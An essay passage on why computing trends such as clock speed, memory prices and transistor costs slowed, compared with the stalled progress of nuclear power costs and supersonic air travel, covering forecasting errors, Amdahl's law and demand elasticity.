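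Then the price rose sharply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high, though part of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory. If prices fell at their 2010 to 2023 pace, they would take about twelve years to return to their earlier level.

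Demand from AI data centres is the main cause. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will account for 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM are expected to rise by another 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The quarterly forecasts for 2027 in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year.

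A shortage is not a technical limit, and new factories could bring prices down again. But prices can move against the technical trend for years, and people who forecast the cost of computing have to predict those movements too.

### The cost of a transistor

For decades each new manufacturing process made transistors much cheaper. Many people in the industry think the steep decline in cost ended with the 28-nanometre process of about 2011. After that, manufacturers had to expose some layers several times to print finer lines, and later had to buy far more expensive machines.

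Chipmakers don't publish their costs, so the evidence is indirect and disputed. Intel said in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC says that its newest process, 2-nanometre, fits at least 15 percent more transistors into a typical chip than its 3-nanometre process. Press reports put the price of a finished wafer at about $30,000 for 2-nanometre and $20,000 for 3-nanometre. If these figures are right and the same share of chips work, each transistor costs roughly 30 percent more (1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30). Customers pay this because the new transistors use less power. Many designers now keep the parts of a product that gain little from shrinking on older, cheaper processes.

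### More processors instead of faster ones

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and designers needed another way to use them. In 2001 Gelsinger had described one, which was to put separate processors, or cores, on the same chip. His colleague Fred Pollack had observed that doubling a processor's area made it only about 1.4 times as fast. Two cores in that doubled area can do almost twice as much work as one if there is enough work for both.

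Using several slower cores also saves power. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage falls by 20 percent, the energy for the same work falls by 36 percent, because it depends on the voltage squared. Chips with two cores reached desktop computers in 2005. TechPowerUp's *Intel Core Ultra 4000 "Nova Lake-S" Preliminary Specs Leaked* describes a planned desktop processor with 28 cores. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores* describes a server processor with up to 256 cores.

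Specialised chips also save energy. A general processor spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions and moving data, and a circuit built for one kind of calculation can skip most of this. Graphics chips, for example, apply the same few operations to thousands of numbers at once, which suits images, physical simulations and AI models.

In 2017 the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argued that computing's long growth had required exponential growth at three levels: the chip, the complete computer system and the community of users. Faster chips are of little use if memory or cooling holds the system back, and chip makers can't afford the next factory unless many more people buy the faster systems. When one technology neared its limit, the industry switched to another, as when it moved from faster clocks to more cores. Denning and Lewis calculated that the fastest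 computers had improved by a factor of a trillion between 1965 and 2015, doubling about every 15 months, and expected exponential growth to continue for decades.

The argument is a good explanation of how performance could keep rising after 2004, but a weaker reason to expect the next jump to come in time. Stine also relied on new kinds of vehicle to keep his speed curve climbing. The record of the fastest computers reflects bigger budgets as well as better technology, because a laboratory can double a machine's speed by buying twice as many processors.

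Another weakness is that not every program can run in parallel. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, examined this problem in 1967. If a fraction s of a program's running time consists of steps that must follow one another, then n cores speed the program up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n).

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 10 of those minutes cannot be divided.

| Cores | Running time | Speed-up |
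|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 minutes | 1 |
| 4 | 32.5 minutes | 3.1 |
| 16 | 15.6 minutes | 6.4 |
| 256 | 10.4 minutes | 9.7 |
| Unlimited | 10 minutes | 10 |

A single core that was 256 times as fast would finish the whole job in 23 seconds. Faster clocks sped up nearly every existing program without any changes. To benefit from more cores, programmers have to rewrite their software, and some software hardly benefits.

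Denning and Lewis answered with a point made by the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more cores often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old one sooner. If the part that can run in parallel grows with the number of cores, 256 cores can do in the same 100 minutes what would take one core 10 + 90 × 256 = 23,050 minutes, a speed-up of about 230. This argument works well for weather forecasts, web searches and large collections of data, but it does not help someone who wants one long chain of calculations to finish sooner.

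### Steps and plateaus in other technologies

Such interruptions are common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects 11 data series on technologies such as locomotives, bridges and particle accelerators. They contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. In 1937, for instance, record bridge spans stopped growing for 45 years.

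AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. Several of the series measure records, which stay flat whenever nobody tries to break them, and some of the plateaus coincide with the Second World War. The only series from computing or communications is for optical fibre, where progress halted for five years from 1985. The collection therefore shows that plateaus often last for decades, but not how common they are in computing. By AI Impacts' standard, disk density would probably not count as having stopped.

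In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built such pauses into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It uses the history of a technology, and of other technologies, to estimate how large the next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive. For incandescent lamps, the average step was about 12 percent and the average wait was almost 20 years. For magnetic disks, the averages were about 42 percent and 15 months.

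The Step And Wait model was tested on 25 technologies by forecasting the five years to 2009 from earlier data. It was the most accurate model, or tied for the most accurate, on ten of them. When the models used only past performance, the exponential model's typical error was nearly twice that of assuming no change. Step And Wait was only slightly better than assuming no change, but it improved considerably when it also used information such as the number of competing technologies.

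Disks were an exception, as DSHR's Blog pointed out. Their steps were so frequent that a smooth exponential curve fitted almost as well. Five years is also a short test. Over that period, assuming no change causes little error for a slow technology such as the lamp, but is wrong by a factor of almost six for a quantity that doubles every two years.

### The choice of measure

Computing's forecasting record looks better if people choose the measure after seeing which trends continued. Gelsinger forecast that chips in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 gigahertz, and perform more than a trillion operations a second. He was right about the number of transistors. His clock speed was five to eight times too high, since desktop processors still ran below 4 gigahertz. Graphics chips could perform a trillion simple operations a second by then, but ordinary processors could not,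 so the forecast was right on two of its three measures if graphics chips count and on only one if they don't.

The table shows how far off a forecast would have been if it had extended each old rate for ten years past the slowdown. The last column assumes growth continued at the average rate after the slowdown.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Error after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | +48% a year, 1991–2001 | +2% a year, 2004–2026 | about 40-fold |
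| Speed of a single program | +52% a year, 1996–2004 | +21% a year, 2004–2012 | about 10-fold |
| Disk density | +59% a year, 1990–2005 | +25% a year, 2005–2015 | about 12-fold |
| Memory price per bit | −34% a year, 1972–2010 | −12% a year, 2010–2023 | about 20-fold |

These errors are larger than those in air travel over the same length of time, because the faster a trend has been, the larger the error from wrongly assuming that it will continue. Someone who extended the 5.6 percent annual growth in travel speed for ten years after 1958 would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.7.

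Averaging over long periods can also hide a slowdown. The Computer History Museum notes that disk density grew at about the same yearly rate as the number of transistors on a chip. This is true of 1957 to 2015 as a whole, but growth in the last decade of that period was less than half as fast as in the fifteen years before it. Sood and colleagues make a related criticism of Moore's law, arguing that it is "intrinsically flexible and susceptible to hindsight bias" because people apply it to many quantities without fixing the rate.

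This criticism does not apply to the transistor count. In 1975, Moore specified that measure and predicted that it would double every two years, long before anyone could know that its growth would outlast that of clock speed. But his 1965 argument was about cost, and the cost per transistor is one of the trends that stalled. A buyer in 1975 who took Moore's law to mean that transistors would keep getting cheaper at the same pace would have been right until about 2010 and increasingly wrong after that.

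Even after slowing down, computing mostly improved faster than transport had at its best. The speed of a single program grew by 21 percent a year in the eight years after 2004, almost four times the annual growth in travel speed between 1900 and 1958. Clock speed is the closest parallel to airliner speed, since both nearly stopped rising. But chip designers could still sell more computing power by adding a second core, whereas adding a second aircraft did not shorten the trip across the Atlantic.

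## Nuclear power and faster air travel

Around 1970 the world's nuclear capacity was growing almost as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, put it at 7 gigawatts in 1965 and expected about 92 by 1975, a doubling every 2.7 years. (A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, roughly the output of one large reactor.) But this trend measured how many reactors people had built, not how much reactors had improved, and capacity could grow for years even if each new reactor cost more than the last.

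### Forecasts of nuclear capacity

Goodman and Krymm also collected successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The country actually had about 52 gigawatts that year.

| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (gigawatts) | Multiple of actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

The earliest forecast came closest, and it was too low. Later forecasts rose because utilities were ordering reactors so quickly. Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* reported that utilities planned 30 nuclear plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967, and that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, kept raising its projections. Yet none of the plants ordered in this boom was running at the beginning of 1970, according to a 1978 account quoted in Cooper's *The Economics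 of Nuclear Reactors* (2009). The AEC was relying on orders, whereas Moore had counted the components on chips that Fairchild had made.

The forecasts for 2000 were much further off. In 1972 the AEC expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by then, and in December 1974 it expected between 850 and 1,400. The country had about 98 gigawatts in 2000, so even the low end of each range was more than eight times too high. Goodman and Krymm, writing for the International Atomic Energy Agency, expected 3,600 gigawatts worldwide, but the world had about 350. American capacity has hardly changed since. CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* puts it at 102.5 gigawatts in 2025, using a measure that gives slightly higher figures.

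Part of the error came from overestimating electricity demand. Forecasters expected electricity use to keep growing by 7 or 8 percent a year, but Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that it grew by only 2.9 percent a year between 1974 and 1993. Over the 26 years to 2000, annual growth of 7.5 percent would have multiplied demand by 6.6, while 2.9 percent would have multiplied it by 2.1. Slower demand growth therefore explains a factor of about three in the error, and other causes must account for the remaining factor of three to five.

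Forecasters were lowering their estimates of nuclear capacity even though the price of oil had quadrupled between December 1973 and February 1974. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost a quarter as much as oil for the same electricity, but the estimates fell because the plants cost too much to build.

### Costs three times the estimate

Farmer and Lafond (2015) write in *How predictable is technological progress?* that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They cite Cooper, who used a government study of 75 plants. Gielecki and Hewlett reproduce the study's figures, which are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, so general inflation can't explain the overruns. These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in one night.

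| Construction began | Plants | First estimate | Final cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

The average ratio is about three. The table covers only twelve years of construction starts, so "several decades" overstates its span, but the error did recur. Cooper found that the first cost estimates for a new generation of reactors, published between 2001 and 2004, were about a third of what the plants completed in the 1990s would have suggested. Cooper argues strongly against nuclear power, but the later record supports him on this point. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the expected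 price of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. The price kept rising until the reactors started up in 2023 and 2024.

Utilities learned to raise their estimates, but costs rose faster. Manufacturers moved to large plants before they had much experience with small ones. Large plants were supposed to be cheaper per kilowatt, but they took so much longer to build that the delays cost more than the size saved. Estimated construction times rose from just over four years to just over six, while actual times reached almost ten. Interest makes delay particularly expensive. If a utility spends $1 billion at an even pace and pays 10 percent interest, the interest comes to about $280 million over five years and $670 million over ten.

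Slow construction also made it harder for companies to learn from experience. A company that needs ten years to finish a plant has to order the next few before it knows what went wrong with the first. Most American plants were also custom designs. Under industry guidelines, the cost of a standard design should fall by about 6 percent each time its total installed capacity doubles. Eash-Gates and colleagues tested this on the four American designs with the most capacity. Costs rose for all four as companies built more of them, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

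Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the cost increase for one standard Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987, so the reactor hardware was not the main reason. Builders also got less done per hour. In one survey, workers were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled time, mostly because they were waiting for tools or materials, or another crew was in the way. Builders have to solve such problems again at each new site, while a factory can fix them once.

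Safety rules changed while plants were under construction, so builders had to tear out and replace finished work. After a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, regulators tightened the rules for every plant in the country. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990.

One failure in the nuclear industry could therefore raise everyone's costs for years. Chipmakers, by contrast, just threw bad chips away, and in the simple model of Moore's cost curve, the cheapest chip to make was one that failed 63 percent of the time. Engineers were free to try things that might not work, which is much harder to justify with a reactor.

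### Was regulation to blame?

Some researchers think nuclear power was progressing well until policy held it back. Lang (2017) found that costs were falling rapidly until the late 1960s and 1970s, and calculated that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth as much if the early trend had continued. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. According to a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three researchers worked, the steep American increase was an outlier. Costs rose more slowly in France, and in South Korea they fell continuously. South Korea began by importing proven foreign designs, and a single utility designs, builds and runs all its plants.

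Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to “Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors”*, object that the Korean figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited. They also think the French record looks better than it was. The official French total of €73 billion leaves out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and they put the full cost, including interest, at €106 billion. Of the seven countries, only South Korea shows falling costs in the modern era.

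Koomey and colleagues are also right to distrust the early decline in American reactor costs, on which Lang's calculation depends. That decline comes from comparing small demonstration reactors with the first commercial plants. Manufacturers sold those plants at fixed prices and, as Gielecki and Hewlett note, bore substantial unexpected costs themselves. The price to customers could therefore fall even if the plants were no cheaper to build.

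The dates make it hard to blame the American nuclear industry's decline entirely on regulation after Three Mile Island. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 already cost twice their estimates, and 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident. Regulation clearly did matter, though. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the rising cost of one component, the containment building, and attributed about 30 percent of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. They attributed about another 30 percent to design changes, some of them also made for safety, and much of the rest to declining performance that no rule required. The building accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so these shares are at best a rough guide to the plant as a whole.

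Recent experience in China suggests that a stable programme can at least stop costs from rising. Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025) attributes China's falling construction costs to standard designs, domestic components and coordinated industrial policy.

Better policy would probably have given the United States more reactors at lower cost, but not progress nearly as fast as that of chips. Even if Lang is entirely right, a tenfold difference in cost over 45 years amounts to about 5 percent a year. The price of computer memory fell by 34 percent a year for almost four decades.

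### Concorde and the supersonic forecasts

Air travel stalled in a different way, because engineers did reach the predicted speed for a while. Extending the 1900–1958 speed trend from the Boeing 707 gives about 2,150 kilometres an hour in 1974. Concorde, the British-French airliner, cruised at that speed and entered service in January 1976, but forecasts of how many airlines would want it were wrong.

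In 1961 Douglas publicized a design for an airliner that would fly at three times the speed of sound, perhaps by 1970. AirVectors reports that the manufacturer expected to sell hundreds. Forecasts presented to an International Air Transport Association conference in 1967 put the market at 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978, according to FlightGlobal. That year British and French industry officials projected sales of 350 Concordes by 1980. They warned that sales could be up to 40 percent lower if the sonic boom kept the aircraft from flying over land, according to Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015).

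The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft, but only 14 flew for airlines, seven each for British Airways and Air France. That is one twenty-fifth of the 1967 projection, and one fifteenth of the version that allowed for the sonic boom. In 1971, Congress ended funding for the larger American airliner, the Boeing 2707, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

### Drag and the sonic boom

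Drag is the force with which air resists a moving aircraft. It is

D = ½ × ρ × v² × C × A,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, A is the wing area and C is a coefficient that depends mainly on the aircraft's shape. The energy needed to overcome drag is the force times the distance.

About 11 kilometres up, a cubic metre of air weighs 0.36 kilograms. An airliner flying there at 250 metres a second (900 kilometres an hour), with 280 square metres of wing and a drag coefficient of 0.025, meets about 79,000 newtons of drag. Overcoming this drag takes 79 megajoules per kilometre, or 315 megajoules at twice the speed in the same air.

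A faster aircraft can avoid this penalty by flying higher. In air a quarter as dense, roughly 20 kilometres up, the drag at double speed is back to 79,000 newtons. If the drag coefficient stayed the same, supersonic flight would need no more energy per kilometre than ordinary flight. But above the speed of sound the aircraft creates shock waves, which add drag, and the slender wings that reduce this extra drag are less efficient at producing lift. A Boeing 747 gets about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, and Concorde got about 7 at its cruising speed. Each tonne of Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much energy per kilometre. Concorde also weighed about twice as much per passenger. Its engines were very efficient at high speed, which recovered some of the loss, but it still burned at least three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747.

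The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, not just when it passes the speed of sound, as people often imagine. From Concorde's altitude it can cover a strip close to 100 kilometres wide, so a single flight across the United States could disturb people over about 400,000 square kilometres. The American government banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

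The sonic boom limited Concorde's routes, but it can't explain most of the shortfall in sales, since the officials who forecast sales in 1967 had allowed for it and still predicted far too many. Pan Am and TWA, two of the most important potential buyers, gave up their options in January 1973, before the ban took effect and before the price of oil quadrupled. The higher oil price then made an aircraft that burned so much fuel even harder to sell. As with reactors, a single accident also had serious consequences. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, the fleet stayed out of passenger service for more than a year, and both airlines retired it in 2003.

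In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* still estimated that airlines might buy about 400 improved supersonic aircraft by 2010, provided that someone could make one economical and environmentally acceptable. Nobody did, and in late 2026 no supersonic airliner is in service. The American company Boom flew a small demonstrator past the speed of sound in January 2025 and is developing an airliner called Overture. NASA's X-59, designed to reduce the sonic boom to a quieter thump, first flew in October 2025. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Lifting the ban would open more routes but wouldn't reduce fuel costs.

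### Slow fundamentals or bad policy?

Vaclav Smil thinks outcomes like these are normal and computing is the exception. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, he argues that the basic technologies of energy, materials and transport mostly improve by 1.5 to 3 percent a year. For example, the efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5 percent a year in the twentieth century, and that of new American cars by 2.5 percent a year from 1973 to 2014. The "curse" in his title is that Moore's law has led people to expect all technologies to improve as fast as computing.

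This is a useful correction to careless optimism, but it would have been less useful to a forecaster in 1958. By then, travel speed had risen by 5.6 percent a year for 58 years, about twice Smil's upper limit. The growth rate falls within his range only if the long plateau is included, which brings the average for 1900 to 2014 down to 2.9 percent a year. Nuclear construction costs, which more than tripled in ten years, also fall outside the range.

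Solar power and lithium-ion batteries are both energy technologies, and both improved at several times the rates in Smil's range. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. Since 1980 the price of solar modules had fallen by about 10 percent a year. The price of lithium-ion battery cells fell by about 97 percent between 1991 and 2018, or 12 percent a year.

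Smil would reply that he groups solar cells with chips, as products of the same revolution in electronics. Both use silicon, but chips improved mainly by shrinking, and a smaller solar cell catches less sunlight. The efficiency of solar cells improved at about the pace he describes. Commercial modules turned roughly 8 percent of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 16 percent in 2012, a gain of just over 2 percent a year. Most of the fall in price came from cheaper manufacturing. Smil's range therefore seems to fit efficiency better than cost.

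J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology, gives a different explanation in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* A blog review, *J. Storrs Hall is impatient* (2023), quotes his claim that a technology's failure to meet the expectations of mid-century science fiction is "strongly correlated with its energy intensity". Hall points out that American energy use per person grew by about 2 percent a year until the late 1970s and then levelled off. He blames regulation, lawsuits and a culture that came to regard using energy as wrong in itself.

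The correlation fits the best-known cases. Pocket phones and home computers arrived, while hypersonic airliners and passenger rockets did not. But it fits the rest of Kahn and Wiener's list less well. The two forecasts that Albright's judges rated lowest were both about human hibernation, which would need hardly any energy, and no more than about half of the health and biotechnology forecasts came true. High energy needs may be one reason forecasts fail, but there are many others.

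Hall's case against policy is even weaker for air travel. He argues that a jet flying from Los Angeles to Sydney uses as much energy as putting the jet into orbit would, so physics would allow the trip in under an hour. His energy comparison is roughly right, since reaching orbital speed takes about 30 megajoules per kilogram of aircraft and the flight uses perhaps 20 to 30. But a rocket also has to carry its own oxygen and accelerate the fuel it has not yet burned, so it must weigh many times as much as its payload.

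Governments also helped supersonic flight a great deal. British and French taxpayers paid to develop Concorde, and no law stopped it from flying at full speed over the oceans. The Soviet Union, which had no American-style litigation and no ban on sonic booms over land, flew its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but withdrew it from passenger service in 1978 after 55 flights.

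Solar power and batteries don't settle whether policy was to blame, because governments subsidized nuclear power too. Subsidies helped solar manufacturers more because the resulting sales gave them more practice at making the same product. One gigawatt of capacity takes one large reactor or 2.5 million 400-watt panels. A panel maker can also try a new process on one day's output and discard that output if the process fails. Koomey and colleagues similarly distinguish between gains from making each unit larger and gains from making more units. They think the second effect has been far more powerful in recent energy technology.

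But mass production alone is not enough. Manufacturers have made cars by the million for a century, yet fuel efficiency improved by only 2.5 percent a year, because every car still has to be large enough to hold a person and has to move that bulk through the air.

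## Demand for computation and demand for travel speed

Mass production lowers costs only if people buy the output. Transistors could physically be made smaller, but each generation of chips needed a more expensive factory than the last, so chipmakers needed their total revenue to rise even as the price of a transistor fell.

### How a falling price can pay for research

Whether revenue rises when a price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. If the elasticity has a constant value e, people buy a quantity

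Q = a × P^(−e),

where P is the price and a reflects the size of the market. Halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^e and revenue, which is price times quantity, by 2^(e − 1).

| Elasticity | Quantity after the price halves | Revenue after one halving | Revenue after ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.03 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 32 |
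| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 1,024 |

Suppose a company sells 100 million memory chips at $10 each and spends 15 percent of its revenue, or $150 million, on research. It then halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, it sells 283 million chips for $1.41 billion and can spend $212 million on research for the next generation. If the elasticity is 0.5, it sells 141 million chips for $707 million, and its research budget shrinks to $106 million just as the next generation becomes harder to develop.

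Flamm (1993), in *An Analytic Assessment of "Dumping" in DRAMS*, estimated that a company had to spend between $250 million and $500 million, mostly on research and development, before it could mass-produce one-megabit memory chips. In Flamm's model, fourteen companies could recover an outlay of $250 million each, but only nine could recover $500 million each. If the market had not grown, it would have supported fewer companies with each generation of chips, and eventually none.

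### What economists measured

Flamm warned that little reliable information existed on how demand for memory responded to price, but collected three earlier estimates and added a new one. The last row of the table comes from a recent study of AI models.

| Product | Data | Method | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Published 1980 | Graph of price per bit against bits sold | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Memory, worldwide | Published 1986 | Simple regression of the same two quantities | 1.8 |
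| Chips used in computers | Published 1985 | Calculation that assumes chip use rises in proportion to computer output | 1.6 |
| One-megabit memory chips | Quarterly, 1985–1989 | Regression that also includes national income and the prices of older chips | 1.5 |
| Use of AI language models | Daily, 2025 | Comparison of sellers offering the same model | 1.1 |

The two highest estimates probably exaggerate the effect of price. If the price per bit falls by 30 percent a year while sales rise by 90 percent, plotting one against the other gives an elasticity of 1.8, even if much of the growth came from a booming economy or from a new product that would have sold well at the old price.

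Flamm tried to separate these causes but had little data. The standard error of the 1.5 estimate is 0.49, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5. Some buyers of one-megabit chips would otherwise have bought older chips, so demand for memory as a whole was less elastic than demand for that one type. The estimates make an elasticity above one likely but don't establish it.

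Over short periods, demand for memory hardly responds to price. Evertiq reported that the price per gigabit was 47 percent higher in January 2018 than a year earlier. The number of bits sold still grew by an average of 13 percent, compared with the roughly 20 percent producers had come to expect. If the higher price caused the whole shortfall, the elasticity was less than 0.2. A phone maker can't redesign its products in a few months, but over ten years engineers can invent products that only make sense with cheap memory. Chipmakers who cut prices therefore had to wait for much of the extra revenue.

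*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay for AI models by the token, a short piece of text. When one seller of a model was one percent cheaper than another, it got about 1.1 percent more use. Some of that use came from rival sellers, so the elasticity of the whole market must be lower. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run, though they don't rule out an increase over several years.

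They also found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price that developers paid per token hardly changed, because developers had moved to better models instead of paying less for the same capability. A later version of the study, quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this with personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their capabilities grew by orders of magnitude.

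### A new use at each lower price

Demand for most products eventually weakens as they get cheaper, because people have all they want. For a long time this didn't happen with computers, because new programs let the same machine do different jobs. As computing got cheaper, more of these jobs became worth doing, since a job that isn't worth $10 may still be well worth $1.

In the following example, each use needs a certain number of units of computation and becomes worthwhile at a certain price.

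| Price per unit | Use that becomes worthwhile | Units it needs | Total units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Aircraft design | 1,000 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 | Payrolls | 20,000 | 21,000 | $210,000 |
| $1 | Spreadsheets | 400,000 | 421,000 | $421,000 |
| $0.10 | Video | 8 million | 8.42 million | $842,000 |

Revenue doubles each time the price falls by a factor of ten, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.3. But no single use in the table has elastic demand. Aircraft designers never buy more than 1,000 units, however cheap computation becomes. If nobody had invented digital video, the last price cut would have reduced revenue to $42,100, a tenth of its previous level.

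The real sequence was similar. Military and space customers bought nearly all chips in 1964, and calculators, personal computers and mobile phones followed as prices fell. Existing users also benefited. Brynjolfsson (1994), in *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, calculated that information technology was worth about three times as much to American buyers in 1987 as they had paid for it. That gave them good reason to keep buying, but the revenue to build new factories had to come largely from new uses.

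### An hour of travel a day

Travel takes time as well as money, and a day has only 24 hours. In the 1970s the transport analyst Yacov Zahavi proposed that urban travellers everywhere spend roughly the same time travelling, between 1.1 and 1.3 hours a day. Schafer and Victor (2000), in *The future mobility of the world population*, put the average at 1.1 hours per person and found that people also devote a predictable share of their income to travel. Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, argued that instinct controls personal travel much more than economic motives do.

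If people spend a fixed amount of time travelling, halving the minutes per kilometre doubles the distance they go. This is an elasticity of demand of exactly one, measured against travel time per kilometre instead of money. *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998) gives an example from Hong Kong harbour, where ferries took about 60 minutes to cross and carried 300,000 people a day. After tunnels cut the crossing to between 5 and 10 minutes, traffic rose to 2 million crossings a day. Total crossing time was 18 million minutes a day on the ferries and between 10 and 20 million in the tunnels.

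The evidence for a universal constant is much weaker than this example suggests. Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant, except perhaps as an average over very large populations. In one comparison of twelve countries, travel time ranged from 39 to 90 minutes a day, though the researchers called this a "remarkably narrow range". Travel times rose in the Osaka region between 1970 and 2000, and also in three of the four largest French metropolitan areas studied. Zahavi counted only people who had made at least one motorized trip, because that gave stable results and averaging over everyone did not. Mokhtarian and Chen reasonably object that this amounts to choosing the data that fit the theory. Even *Regularities in travel demand* (Schafer, 2000), which broadly supports the theory,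 describes the stability as "rather rough".

But the comparison with computing only requires that travel time can't grow very much, not that it stay constant. Ninety minutes is 2.3 times as long as 39 minutes, while the amount of computation people use has grown by many factors of a thousand.

The share of income that people spend on travel seems to be limited too. Ausubel and colleagues put it at 11 to 15 percent in several rich countries. This was far more than people spent on computers in the 1960s, so aircraft makers had a large market. But if the share stays about the same, total revenue from travel grows only as fast as incomes, and the maker of a faster aircraft has to get most of its revenue from money that would have gone to other forms of travel.

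### From door to door

Passengers care about door-to-door time, and a faster aircraft shortens only part of it. The table shows times for a trip from a home near London to an office in New York, with rough assumptions for the time on the ground. The faster aircraft cruises at Concorde's speed, 2.4 times that of an ordinary jet.

| Part of the trip | Hours at 900 km/h | Hours at 2,150 km/h |
|---|---|---|
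| Getting to the airport | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Check-in, security and boarding | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Taxiing, climbing and landing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cruising 5,600 km | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Passport control and baggage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Getting to the office | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 11.0 | 7.4 |

The trip takes 33 percent less time. Amdahl applied the same arithmetic to computer programs; here, the time outside the cruise is the part that doesn't speed up. Even at infinite cruising speed, the trip would take 4.8 hours.

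Each increase in speed also saves less time than the one before. An ocean liner of 1900, travelling at 35 kilometres an hour, took almost a week to cover the distance. The jet saved more than six days, and Concorde saved another 3.6 hours. An airliner twice as fast as Concorde would save only another 1.3 hours, and its passengers would have to pay for the extra energy.

Cheaper flights mattered more than faster ones. *Frontiers of Engineering* (2007) links the growing share of air travel to the drastic fall in its cost. Ausubel and colleagues report that the distance passengers flew grew fiftyfold in the fifty years to the late 1990s, although airliners got no faster for most of that time.

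### Was demand really different?

An observer in 1958 would have had little reason to think demand for travel speed was about to run out. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that travel per person in the United States, including walking, had grown by 2.7 percent a year since 1880, enough for a fourteenfold increase in a century. People had also found new uses for faster transport, such as commuting from suburbs and taking holidays abroad.

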